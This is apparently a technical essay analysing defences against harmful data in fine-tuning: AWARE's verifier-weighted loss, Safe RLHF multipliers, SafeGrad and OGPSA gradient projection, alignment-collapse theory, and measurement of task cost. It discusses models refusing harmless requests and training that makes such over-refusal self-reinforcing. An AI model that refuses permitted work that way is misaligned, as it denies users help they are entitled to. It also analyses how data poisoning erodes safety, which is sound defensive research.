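A developer who trains against a verifier's score must decide how much weight to give it relative to the task loss. The choice matters most with poisoned data. If the training answer to the grandmother's-password prompt is a scam message, a step that lowers the task loss raises the alignment loss, and vice versa, which is called gradient conflict. The developer can fix the weight in advance, adjust it during training, set it separately for each example, or remove the conflicting part of one gradient.

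### What a fixed weight does to one answer

A small calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows what a fixed λ does. Suppose the model can give two answers to a prompt: the one in the training data, with probability π, and an alternative, with probability 1 − π. The verifier scores the data's answer lower than the alternative by a gap δ (not the small constant in the advantage formula). Average misalignment is then δπ plus a constant, so training minimises

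−log π + λδπ.

The derivative, −1/π + λδ, is zero at π = 1/(λδ). A probability cannot exceed 1, so training ends at

π = min(1, 1/(λδ)).

If the answer in the training data is a scam message that scores 0 and the alternative is a refusal that scores 1, then δ = 1. The scam message's final probability is 10% when λ = 10 and 100% when λ ≤ 1, the same as with no penalty.

If the data's answer is correct but the verifier wrongly scores it 0.25 below the alternative, then with λ = 10 the model gives the correct answer only 40% of the time. Task performance therefore falls partly because λ multiplies the verifier's errors. A weight that limits a harmful answer to 10% also makes the model less likely to give any correct answer that the verifier wrongly scores more than 0.1 below the alternative.

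AWARE divides the score differences by their standard deviation, which makes this worse. With two possible answers, the gap between their scores cancels out of the advantages, so the end point depends only on λ and the number of samples. The last column below assumes four samples per prompt.

| λ | Raw scores, gap of 1 | Raw scores, gap of 0.25 | AWARE's advantages, any gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
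| 1 | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 6% |

With λ = 10, a correct answer that the verifier consistently scores 0.05 too low ends at 6%, the same as a scam message. Real models have many possible answers to each prompt and rarely train to the exact minimum, so the table shows only the direction of the effect.

Bhatt and colleagues ran AWARE's fixed-weight loss on poisoned data with λ at 0.1 and at 10. At 0.1, the harmful score remained high, as the table suggests. At 10, the task loss diverged and BERTScore, which measures how close an answer is in meaning to the reference answer, collapsed. The harmful score still didn't stay low, which the illustration doesn't predict. Noise is a likely reason. The illustration uses the exact average gradient, while the real update relies on four samples, and λ = 10 multiplies their noise by ten.

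The paper concludes that scaling λ cannot resolve the conflict. The evidence for this is weak, because it tested only two values a hundredfold apart, one clearly too small and the other clearly too large. It did not test λ = 1, the obvious value to try between them.

### Adjusting the weight to meet a safety target

A developer can also choose the level of safety and let training find the weight. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) did this in reinforcement learning, alongside a supervised loss on Alpaca data. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of answers for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness, and labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model, which gives positive scores to harmful answers and negative scores to harmless ones.

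Training maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a target. After each update of the model, the multiplier changes too:

ln λ_new = ln λ + α λ (average cost − target).

The average cost is a moving average over recent answers, and α sets how fast λ changes. In the third round of training, λ started at 1, α was 0.04 and the target was −3. If the average cost is −1, it exceeds the target by 2, so ln λ rises by 0.08 and λ becomes 1.08. If the average cost is −4 instead, λ falls to 0.96. Dai and colleagues also divide the reinforcement-learning loss by 1 + λ, which gives the reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ). A large λ therefore cannot make the update much larger, whereas a large weight can in AWARE's fixed-weight loss.

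The factor λ on the right of the formula makes the multiplier slow to recover from a low value. If the average cost were 2 above the target, λ would need about 13 updates to rise from 1 to 10 but more than 1,200 to rise from 0.01 to 1. A lower limit on λ would avoid this delay.

Dai and colleagues compared their adjusted multiplier with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, using GPT-4 to judge how often each model's answers beat those of the starting model, Alpaca-7B. The weights 0.01 and 0.5 favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and the weights from 5 to 100 did the opposite. The moderate weights, 1 and 2, gave more balanced results but still did worse than the adjusted multiplier. This is better evidence against a fixed weight than AWARE's two runs. Their best-known result, a fall in the share of harmful answers from 53.08% to 2.45% over three rounds, is weaker evidence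 for the multiplier, because in each round they also collected new preference data and trained new reward and cost models. The last two rounds also added prompts from fresh attacks.

Because costs are unbounded, a target for their average can be met even when some answers are very harmful. For example, nine answers with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of 10 average −3.5, which meets the target. AWARE's constraint limits this problem by keeping scores between 0 and 1. Among later methods, HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the average with a guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) keeps the original multiplier update and applies it to models that also process images, while *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

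AWARE could use the same idea with its own limit on misalignment, ε:

λ_new = max(0, λ + α (average misalignment − ε)).

The verifier's errors can make the target impossible to reach. Gemma-3-12B, AWARE's default verifier, flagged 12.6% of the harmless items in BeaverTails. If it scored such answers 0.2 and other harmless answers 0.95, average misalignment would be about 0.14 even if every answer were harmless. With ε at 0.05, λ would keep rising and push down more and more correct answers. A developer can avoid this by scoring a set of answers that people have approved, setting ε above their average misalignment, and capping λ.

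### AWARE's gate and its printed formula

One λ for the whole dataset treats a clean example and a poisoned one alike. AWARE instead computes a gate g(x) for each example from the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its k scores. The update becomes

−(1 − g) ∇log π(y | x) − λ g (1/k) Σ Aᵢ ∇log π(ŷᵢ | x),

where Aᵢ is the advantage of the sampled answer ŷᵢ. With the gate at 0, the example gets ordinary SFT. With the gate at 1, it gets only the policy-gradient term. A-Reg's risk score similarly shifts weight between its task loss and its KL penalty, but AWARE's gate depends on the model's current answers and so changes as the model learns.

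Bhatt and colleagues print the gate as

g = (1 − γe^(−σ))(1 − μ^ρ), with γ = 3 and ρ = 2,

and limit the result to the range from 0 to 1. This formula cannot be the one they used. Scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so e^(−σ) is at least 0.61 and γe^(−σ) is at least 1.82. The bracket containing γ is therefore always negative, while the other bracket is never negative. Their product is never above zero, and clipping makes the gate zero for every prompt. AWARE would then reduce to SFT with relabelling, without any policy gradient. Their own plots show the gate starting high and declining during training.

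A likely correction is

g = (1 − e^(−γσ))(1 − μ^ρ).

The corrected form is an inference from the paper's description of the gate. According to that description, a larger γ makes the gate more sensitive to the spread of scores. This is true of the corrected form, whereas a larger γ makes the printed expression more negative. The corrected form doesn't match the whole description, though. According to the paper, a low mean by itself also gives a large gate, but the corrected form gives zero whenever the scores agree, however low they are. The February 2026 version of the paper links to code for the rival methods but not for AWARE, so anyone implementing the gate should look for a later version or a code release.

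For the password prompt with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.05, the mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.426. The corrected form gives

g = (1 − e^(−1.28))(1 − 0.25) = 0.72 × 0.75 = 0.54.

SFT on the training answer keeps 46% of its weight, and the policy-gradient term gets 0.54λ. If all four answers score 0.95, the gate is 0 and SFT keeps its full weight. Verifier errors can also open the gate. If four good answers to a harmless prompt score 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and a mistaken 0.20, the gate is 0.26, so one wrong score reduces the task update by about a quarter.

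With these settings the gate cannot exceed about 0.68, so the weight of the policy-gradient term is at most about 2.1λ times that of SFT. The gate may therefore work partly by keeping the weight moderate, which a fixed weight of 1 or 2 would also do. Testing this would require the value of λ in the gated runs, which is missing from their list of training settings.

In the two-answer illustration, the gate seems to add little by itself. With λ = 1, four samples, and scores of 0.95 for a refusal and 0.05 for a scam message, the probability of the scam message in the training data ends at about 60%, compared with 62% for a fixed weight of 1. The gate strengthens the alignment term when the scores are mixed, but lets SFT dominate again as soon as most samples are refusals.

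This happens because the gate depends on the model's own answers, while SFT trains on the answer in the dataset, which the safety verifier never scores. If the model still refuses the password prompt 98% of the time, all four samples are refusals in about 92% of cases. Their scores are high and nearly equal, so the gate stays almost closed and SFT trains the model on the scam message at close to full strength. The alignment term takes effect only after the model has become less safe. The developer could fix this with little extra compute by having the verifier score the training answer along with the four samples, then reducing the SFT term whenever that answer scores badly.

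### Replacing the training answer

When every sample scores badly, the corrected gate is close to zero, so SFT would train the model on whatever the dataset contains if there were no abstention relabelling. AWARE relabels an example if its samples' scores have a mean below 0.3 and a standard deviation below 0.15. It then sets the gate to zero so that the model trains on the new answer with ordinary SFT.

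Bhatt and colleagues varied the two thresholds while training Llama-3.2-1B on data with 10% harmful examples.

| Relabel if mean is below | and standard deviation is below | Harmful score, Alpaca | Task rating, Alpaca | Harmful score, BioInstruct | Task rating, BioInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | – | 92.5% | 74.2 | 93.1% | 74.6 |
| Never | – | 65.2% | 75.1 | 68.3% | 75.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 42.7% | 75.2 | 43.1% | 75.1 |
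| 0.3 | 0.15 | 33.7% | 75.2 | 37.3% | 75.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 5.8% | 52.1 | 6.5% | 53.6 |

On Alpaca, the gate and the policy gradient together lower the harmful score by 27 points, and relabelling at the default thresholds lowers it by another 32. Neither step lowers the task rating. At the highest thresholds the model is much safer, but the task rating drops by 23 points, which Bhatt and colleagues attribute to refusals of harmless requests. If those refusals were rated 0 and other answers still averaged 75.2, a rating of 52.1 would mean the model refused about 31% of the test prompts.

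The verifier scores a refusal of a harmless request between 0.50 and 0.70, which may explain why task performance drops so suddenly. Such refusals can never trigger relabelling when the mean threshold is 0.3, but they can when it is 0.6. A model that refuses a harmless prompt four times, scoring about 0.55 each time, then gets another refusal to train on, so over-refusal reinforces itself. The looser limit on the standard deviation adds to the problem. Scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.24, so AWARE would discard the training answer even though one sample was good.

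Because the ablation changes both thresholds together, it cannot separate these effects. It also doesn't test any mean threshold between 0.3 and 0.6. Keeping the mean threshold just under 0.5, the lowest score for a harmless refusal, might reduce the harmful score further without starting this feedback loop. The default of 0.3 is a reasonable starting point, but a developer with a different verifier should first check how that verifier scores unnecessary refusals.

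### Projecting the task gradient

Gradient projection, which CGL uses to stabilise its training, gives one objective priority over the other. SafeGrad, the method that Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, developed for providers of fine-tuning services, gives priority to safety. The provider keeps a small trusted set of safety examples, mostly harmful prompts with refusals, and a frozen copy of the safety-trained model. Each training step goes as follows:

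1. Compute the gradient of the task loss, g_task, on a batch of the customer's data.
2. Compute the gradient of a forward KL penalty, g_align, on a batch of the safety examples.
3. If the two gradients conflict, meaning that g_task · g_align is negative, replace the task gradient with g_task − (g_task · g_align / ‖g_align‖²) g_align.
4. Update the model with the resulting task gradient plus w times g_align, where w is usually 1.

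After the projection, the task part of the step is perpendicular to g_align, so it barely changes the alignment loss when the step is small enough.

Yi and colleagues found that conflict increases with the share of harmful data. The cosine between the gradients was 0.02 on clean data, −0.05 with 25% harmful examples and −0.16 with only harmful examples. They then fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples from a film-review sentiment task, with 100 trusted safety examples. The table compares SafeGrad with plain SFT and with SafeInstr, which mixes the safety examples into the training data.

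| Harmful share of the data | Harmful score, SFT | Harmful score, SafeInstr | Harmful score, SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 51.0% | 16.7% | 3.9% |
| 15% | 53.0% | 24.2% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 54.1% | 32.7% | 4.4% |
| 25% | 53.8% | 37.5% | 4.2% |

Average accuracy on the task was 93.7% with SafeGrad and 94.3% with SFT. On GSM8K school mathematics, accuracy was 66.2% with SafeGrad and 60.0% with SFT.

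SafeGrad's protection is impressive, but the experiments don't show how much of it comes from the projection. SafeGrad also adds a KL penalty on harmful prompts, which should protect the model by itself, and Yi and colleagues report no run that uses this penalty without the projection. At a cosine of −0.05, the projection removes a component only 5% as long as the task gradient, though this could still matter because the component may point the same way at every step.

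Without the KL penalty, and with SFT on the refusals as the alignment loss, SafeGrad's projection gave a harmful score of 11.7% at 20% harmful data, compared with 32.7% for SafeInstr. This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the projection, because SafeGrad takes a batch of safety examples at every step. It therefore uses them far more often than SafeInstr, where they make up a small part of the dataset.

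SafeGrad is much less sensitive to its weight than AWARE's fixed-weight loss. Raising w from 0.5 to 100 lowered the harmful score from 4.4% to 3.4% and accuracy from 93.9% to 92.8%. One reason may be that the alignment loss covers only the safety prompts. AWARE's policy-gradient term scores answers to the task prompts themselves, so a high weight amplifies the verifier's errors on those prompts. A KL penalty's gradient also falls to zero once the model matches the reference, whereas AWARE's advantages stay at full size as long as the scores differ at all. The sentiment task is easy, however, and accuracy might fall further on a harder one.

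SafeGrad needs few safety examples. With ten, its harmful score was 4.6%, compared with 31.5% when SFT on the refusals replaced the KL penalty. But it used 27.7 gigabyte-hours of GPU memory, compared with 7.3 for plain SFT and 14.4 for the version without a reference model.

Combining the projection with AWARE's policy gradient would be riskier. In the two-answer illustration, the task and alignment gradients on a prompt point in exactly opposite directions, so giving priority to the alignment gradient deletes the whole task update. The model would not learn the scam message, but it also would not learn a correct answer that the verifier had wrongly marked down. A weight would let the model keep part of the task update. SafeGrad avoids this problem because its alignment gradient comes from trusted examples.

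### Projecting the safety gradient

The same operation can protect the task instead. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use it during safety training, where the risk is that the model loses general ability. Their method, OGPSA, takes small datasets that represent abilities such as reasoning, coding and truthfulness, and computes a gradient on each. It turns these gradients into a set of perpendicular directions of length 1, the columns of a matrix U, and discards any direction that nearly duplicates another. Each safety gradient then becomes

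g_safe − U(Uᵀ g_safe).

The subtracted part is the component of the safety gradient along the protected directions. The developer recomputes U at regular intervals because these directions shift as the model changes.

Unlike SafeGrad, OGPSA removes the part of a safety update that would change the protected losses even when the gradients agree, so it also discards changes that would improve reasoning. Sun and colleagues prove that the remaining update is the steepest way to lower the safety loss without changing the protected losses, but the proof holds only for very small steps.

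The projection method was tested on models trained first by SFT and then by direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The average gain across the tests rose from 33.98% to 42.74% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 19.74% to 32.98% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. That average combines safety with general abilities, so it does not by itself show how much general ability the projection preserved.

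OGPSA makes sense when the developer trusts the task data and worries that safety training will damage the model. Its order of priority would be a mistake for someone fine-tuning on possibly poisoned data. If the protected gradient came from the customer's data, the projection would remove the part of the safety update that opposes the scam message.

### The curvature objection

Projection removes only the gradient conflict present at a given step. Yi and colleagues found almost no conflict on clean data, so SafeGrad's projection would rarely act there, but training on clean data can still erode refusals. Guo and colleagues saw safety collapse even on the benign examples whose gradients conflicted least, and concluded that conflict is sufficient but not necessary for the damage. They traced the change to the later layers, where benign training made the safety behaviour more sensitive to small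 changes in the weights.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how fine-tuning can damage safety even when the task gradient doesn't conflict with it at first. The theory assumes that safety is sensitive to weight changes along only a few directions. A task gradient may start at right angles to all of them and still turn towards them later, because the gradient changes as the weights move.

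A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows the mechanism. Both start at 0. The task loss is −a − cab, and the safety loss is ½Fb², where F says how sensitive safety is to b. At the start, lowering the task loss means increasing a, and b has no effect, so the task gradient doesn't conflict with safety. Once a is above zero, however, increasing b lowers the task loss too. After a short training time t, a is about t and b is about ct²/2, so the safety loss is about

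Fc²t⁴/8.

The damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time makes it sixteen times larger. Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this law for early training and use it to explain why safety can seem stable for a while and then collapse. They argue that defences based on first-order gradients, including projection, fail for the same reason.

The objection is strong against a method that avoids only the sensitive directions identified before training. It is weaker against SafeGrad, which computes a new alignment gradient at every step. In the toy model, the safety loss has a gradient of Fb along b as soon as b moves away from zero. SafeGrad then removes the part of the task update that would increase b, while its alignment term pulls b back toward zero. Springer and colleagues acknowledge that continually updated projections could track the sensitive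 directions. SafeGrad can still miss damage on kinds of prompts that its safety examples don't represent.

In their experiments, they fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and checked whether the overlap between the weight change and the sensitive directions matched the harm in the models' answers. The overlap mostly matched the harm with full fine-tuning, although one set of Alpaca examples chosen to damage safety had little more overlap than harmless data. The relationship was unclear with LoRA, which both AWARE and SafeGrad use. The experiments don't test the fourth-power law or any projection defence.

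Springer and colleagues describe the damage as unavoidable, but the proof holds only if the task and safety directions are coupled. In the toy model, c couples them, and b never moves if c is zero. Some of their LoRA runs show no measurable damage. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Llama model's harm rating was 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after training on school mathematics.

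## Measuring the cost to task performance

Fine-tuning with an alignment term can make a model safer but worse at the task the developer wanted it to learn. The alignment cost is the task score after plain SFT minus the task score after fine-tuning with the term. If an office assistant answers 62% of its test questions correctly after plain SFT and 60% with the term, the cost is 2 percentage points. Setting the term's weight, λ, to 0 removes both the cost and the protection, so the cost is hard to interpret without the harmful scores of both models.

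### A protocol

A fair measurement has six parts.

1. Tune the plain SFT baseline as carefully as the new method, and also test the model from before fine-tuning.
2. Train each method at several weights, for example λ = 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10.
3. Choose an acceptable harmful score in advance, and compare the methods' task scores at that level.
4. Count how often each model refuses harmless requests.
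5. Repeat every run with several random seeds, which change the order of the data and other chance elements of training.
6. Give every method the same compute.

The untuned model's score shows how much SFT improved task performance. A 2-point loss from the penalty is minor if SFT gained 20 points and serious if it gained 3.

Comparing methods at equal safety matters because each method's default setting gives only one point on its trade-off curve. Suppose that, at their default weights, method A has a harmful score of 30% and an accuracy of 62%, while method B has 5% and 57%. B is five points less accurate at these settings. A stronger weight takes A to 10% and 58%, and a weaker one takes B to 20% and 61%. Interpolating linearly between B's two points gives an accuracy of about 58.3% at a harmful score of 10%, so the methods are practically equal there. The developer should choose the weights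 on separate validation data, because picking the best of many runs on the test set makes any method look better than it is.

Matching compute is harder. By the rough estimate given earlier, AWARE needs about twenty times as much arithmetic as SFT for a 1B model. Running SFT for twenty times as many epochs would probably just make the model overfit, but the developer could use the same compute to try more learning rates and stopping points. As another useful baseline, the developer could run the verifier once over the training answers, replace the bad ones with refusals and then apply ordinary SFT. If that works equally well, the policy gradient isn't worth its extra compute.

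The choice of task can also hide the cost. With a forward KL penalty of weight β = 1, the end-point formula for SFT takes a correct answer that the reference gives 90% of the time to 95%, but one that the reference almost never gives to only about 50%. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, found this kind of failure in practice with a KL penalty that was effective against emergent misalignment but performed poorly on OpSwap, a synthetic arithmetic task that requires behaviour very different from the original model's. At least one test task should therefore be something the model cannot already do.

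They also measured coherence, meaning whether answers to general questions still made sense. Mixing many extra safety examples into the training data made more of the answers incoherent, particularly when the examples were refusals. Neither a harmfulness score nor a score on one narrow task would have revealed this.

### How small a cost a test can detect

GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, has 1,319 test questions. If a model answers 60% of them correctly, the standard error of its score is

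√(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,319) ≈ 0.013, or about 1.3 points.

The standard error of a model's score is the typical amount the score would change with a different sample of questions. The difference between two models tested on separate samples has a standard error √2 times as large, or 1.9 points, and a 95% margin of about 3.7 points. A measured drop of 2 points is therefore compatible with a true drop of nearly 6 points or with a small gain. A developer using separate samples would need about 9,400 questions for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point drop.

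A paired test makes better use of the same data. Both models answer the same questions, so the developer can look only at the disagreements, where one model is right and the other is wrong. Suppose there are 130 disagreements, and the SFT model is right on 78 of them and the regularised model on 52. The gap is 26 questions, or 2 points. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the gap would have a standard deviation of √130 = 11.4 questions. A gap of 26 is 2.3 times that, which is significant at the usual 5% level. With 264 disagreements and the same gap, the ratio would be only 1.6, and the test would be inconclusive.

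Pairing removes much of the noise from the choice of questions, but it doesn't account for chance in training. By itself, it can show that one trained model is better than another, but not that one method is better. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much results can vary by chance. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on benign data, Alpaca or Dolly, with five seeds for each combination, and tested the models on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained on Dolly for four epochs complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

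Repeated tests of the same model gave different results at a sampling temperature of 0.7, and the results generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. The Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. Two papers may therefore report different harmful scores for the same method because they used different temperatures.

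The number of seeds a developer needs depends on this variation. If task scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, a developer can establish only differences of about 2.3 points or more with three runs per method, and about 1.5 points or more with five. The extreme case from Fraser and colleagues has a nine-point range, which suggests a standard deviation of about four points. With that much variation between seeds, a developer needs many more runs to support a claim that two methods are equally safe.

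### Refusals of harmless requests

A model that refused every request would have a harmful score of zero. Models usually fail less obviously, by refusing requests that only look dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program. Strengthening a model's refusals of harmful prompts can also make it refuse harmless ones like this.

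A low harmful score doesn't show whether a model has started refusing harmless prompts, so over-refusal needs its own test. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models on OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal, and found that they refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of the harmless prompts. The correlation between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests was −0.03, but with only 21 models, a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible. The paper also compared finished models, which differ in many ways, so its result doesn't rule out a trade-off as a developer raises λ for one model.

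Many of the wrongly refused prompts concerned persuasion, political disagreement or other sensitive subjects. Llama-3-8B, for example, refused to create a website with debatable content. A developer's own test set should focus on the harmless requests that most resemble the ones the model should refuse. For the office assistant, one such request might be "Write a text message telling my grandmother how to reset her bank password."

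Context can also make a request harmless, which single prompts don't capture. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces two benchmarks, one with single prompts in which the words that trigger refusals are labelled, and one with requests placed in longer conversations. The paper also shows three ways to reduce false refusals in four Llama models without retraining: telling the model to ignore the trigger words, rephrasing the prompt, and shifting the model's attention. Some of the lost performance may therefore be recoverable after training, though a fair comparison would apply the same fix to every method.

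Counting refusals can miss partial ones. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a judge prompt with a five-point scale. A direct answer gets 1, a hedged or partial one 2, and a plain refusal 3. A refusal that cites policy gets 4, and one that lectures the user or rejects even safe related requests gets 5. The method uses the judge in its training reward, averaged with a reward model's helpfulness score, but a developer could use the same scale for testing. Training that moves many answers from 1 to 2 makes the assistant noticeably less useful, even if the number of outright refusals stays the same.

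### AWARE's results on safety and task quality

Bhatt and colleagues compared AWARE with plain SFT and four other defences. For each run, they took 5,000 examples from Alpaca or BioInstruct and mixed in harmful examples from BeaverTails, at a rate of 10% in the main comparison. They trained every model with LoRA, measured harmful scores on HEx-PHI, and rated task performance with the same GPT-based method as in AWARE's ablations.

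Besides SafeInstr and Constrained SFT, the tests covered PTST, which leaves safety instructions out of the training prompts and adds them when people use the model, and LISA, which alternates between training on task data and on safety data. The table gives the Alpaca results as harmful score/task rating.

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 92.5% / 74.2 | 93.5% / 75.1 | 91.7% / 76.5 |
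| PTST | 81.6% / 74.5 | 80.5% / 74.8 | 78.5% / 76.5 |
| SafeInstr | 85.1% / 74.8 | 84.7% / 74.5 | 81.5% / 75.3 |
| LISA | 58.5% / 65.3 | 38.7% / 67.3 | 34.7% / 69.4 |
| Constrained SFT | 52.3% / 69.5 | 32.7% / 69.5 | 29.3% / 70.7 |
| AWARE | 33.7% / 75.2 | 22.5% / 76.5 | 20.5% / 76.9 |

AWARE has both the lowest harmful score and the highest task rating for every model, so these figures show no trade-off. The pattern on BioInstruct is the same. For the 3B model, the harmful score there fell from 91.3% with SFT to 21.2% with AWARE, and the task rating rose from 74.2 to 76.1.

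The fall in the harmful score is far too large to be noise, but the gain in task quality is much less certain. Across the three models and two datasets, AWARE's rating is 0.4 to 1.9 points above that of plain SFT. Bhatt and colleagues report standard deviations of only 0.2 to 0.4 points over three seeds, which would make most of these gains credible. However, they report the 1B Alpaca run with 10% harmful data twice, with different results for AWARE. Its harmful score is 33.7% and its rating 75.2 in one table, but 34.3% and 76.3 in another. The figures for all the other methods are identical in the two tables. The unexplained 1.1-point gap in AWARE's rating is as large as its lead over SFT, so it is safest to conclude only that AWARE lowers the rating little, if at all.

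If the improvement is real, the verifier's instructions may explain it. Under these instructions, a vague answer to a harmless request scores lower than a helpful one, so the policy gradient rewards helpfulness as well as safety. AWARE would then be using a training signal about answer quality that plain SFT lacks. Running AWARE with a verifier that scores only harm would test this.

The results change when the share of harmful data does. This table gives harmful scores and task ratings for the 1B model on Alpaca.

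| Harmful share of the data | Plain SFT | LISA | Constrained SFT | AWARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.5% / 74.2 | 34.2% / 65.5 | 18.5% / 68.7 | 22.3% / 76.7 |
| 10% | 92.5% / 74.2 | 58.5% / 65.3 | 52.3% / 69.5 | 34.3% / 76.3 |
| 40% | 96.5% / 74.1 | 73.8% / 67.1 | 68.3% / 68.9 | 34.9% / 76.4 |

On clean data, Constrained SFT is 3.8 points safer than AWARE, but its task rating is 8 points lower. The safety difference is uncertain. If the test used all 330 HEx-PHI prompts, the standard error of the difference, without pairing, would be about 3 points. The task difference is much larger than the reported variation between runs, but the two methods were not compared at equal safety. Bhatt and colleagues used the position weights from the original work on Constrained SFT and did not try weaker ones. A weaker constraint might raise the harmful score to AWARE's 22.3% and recover part of the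 lost rating, but it would have to recover nearly all of it to match AWARE.

AWARE's advantage is clearer with poisoned data, because its harmful score hardly changes as the harmful share of the data rises from 10% to 40%, while those of LISA and Constrained SFT keep rising. Oddly, SafeInstr's harmful score falls from 85.1% to 74.1% over the same range. More harmful data should not make a model safer, so either results vary more between runs than the reported standard deviations suggest or the setup differed between these runs.

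### What the scores leave out

None of these numbers measures task accuracy. Besides the judge's rating, Bhatt and colleagues report BERTScore, which does not measure whether an answer is correct. A reminder that gives the grandmother's appointment as Thursday would score almost as well as one that gives the correct day, Tuesday. The two measures can also rank methods differently. For the 1B model on Alpaca, Constrained SFT has a slightly higher BERTScore than plain SFT (34.2 against 33.9) but a much lower rating (69.5 against 74.2).

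The judge's rating is a better guide, but it averages over all the kinds of request in Alpaca, including open questions, sentence completion, mathematics and multiple choice. If mathematics made up a tenth of the test, a 10-point drop in the mathematics rating would lower the overall rating by only 1 point. A developer who cares about one skill needs a test of that skill with answers that code can check.

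The paper reports no over-refusal benchmark, which is a serious gap for a method that trains the model on refusals. The task rating does fall when the model refuses everyday requests, as its collapse under the strictest relabelling thresholds showed. But Alpaca's instructions rarely look dangerous, so a model could keep its rating while refusing harmless requests that do, such as the message about resetting a password.

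The largest model tested has 7 billion parameters. Bhatt and colleagues observe that AWARE's safety gains generally increase with model size, but Constrained SFT improves even faster. On Alpaca, AWARE's lead over Constrained SFT in harmful score shrinks from 18.6 points for the 1B model to 10.2 for the 3B and 8.8 for the 7B. The 7B model is a Qwen and the others are Llamas, so model family may account for some of this change. Still, the results give no reason to assume that the lead would be as large for the much bigger models that companies use.

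### Hallucination and the comparison with TruthRL

Bhatt and colleagues tested AWARE with its truthfulness verifier on SLAQ, a dataset they treated as a source of questions beyond the model's knowledge. A refusal detector first picks out responses in which the model declines to answer, and a judge then labels the rest truthful or hallucinated. The "declined" column below is 100% minus the other two shares. The figures are for Llama-3.2-3B with Alpaca as the task.

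| Method | Hallucinated | Truthful | Declined | Task rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 27.1% | 34.4% | 38.5% | 64.2 |
| Plain SFT | 31.2% | 36.7% | 32.1% | 75.8 |
| R-Tuning | 14.8% | 45.3% | 39.9% | 73.3 |
| UFT | 14.7% | 47.2% | 38.1% | 74.2 |
| TruthRL | 14.1% | 48.7% | 37.2% | 75.4 |
| AWARE | 12.5% | 50.3% | 37.2% | 76.7 |

Plain SFT made the model decline to answer less often and hallucinate more. R-Tuning replaces answers to unfamiliar questions with admissions of ignorance, UFT uses RLHF with a reward that favours caution, and TruthRL uses GRPO with a three-level reward. These three methods and AWARE all cut hallucinations by more than half compared with SFT, but only AWARE also had a higher task rating than SFT.

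AWARE's rate of truthful answers was 1.6 points higher than TruthRL's, and its hallucination rate was 1.6 points lower. The two declined equally often, so greater caution does not explain the difference. On BioInstruct, the hallucination rates were 12.2% for AWARE and 13.7% for TruthRL, and the task ratings were 76.9 and 76.1. AWARE's lead is consistent but small, and the table does not report variation between runs. If the test had 1,000 questions, for example, a 1.6-point gap in hallucination rates would be about one standard error in an unpaired comparison.

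The comparison also doesn't show which part of AWARE is responsible, because TruthRL has no supervised term, uses a different reward and adds a KL penalty. If the questions really lay beyond the model's knowledge, a well-behaved model would decline nearly all of them. But the untuned model answered a third of them truthfully and the AWARE-tuned model answered half, so either the model knew the answers to many of them or the judge was lenient.

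### Seven methods on trade-off curves

*Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke et al., 2025) came closer to the protocol by varying the strength of most of its methods and plotting the resulting curves. It studied how well a model can learn from data that has an unwanted side effect when only a small set of alignment examples is available to prevent that effect. The set was less than a quarter the size of the training data and did not cover every situation where the side effect appeared.

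The seven methods were:

- mixing the alignment examples into the training data, with or without extra weight;
- a KL penalty towards the original model on the alignment examples;
- a penalty on changes in the model's internal representations of those examples;
- gradient projection, applied to the task gradient;
- Safe LoRA, which projects the weight update itself onto directions associated with safety training;
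- direct preference optimisation;
- O-LoRA, which learns the two kinds of data in separate, perpendicular sets of weights.

The first experiment trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, with about 300 alignment examples. The goal was a model that gave bad advice on medical questions but behaved well on everything else. A judge scored answers from 0 to 100, and an answer counted as aligned if it scored at least 80, because the original model never scored lower. Mixing in the alignment examples without extra weight made general behaviour slightly worse. Giving them more weight improved behaviour but reduced task performance. Every method involved a trade-off between the two, and the KL penalty and preference optimisation gave the best ones.

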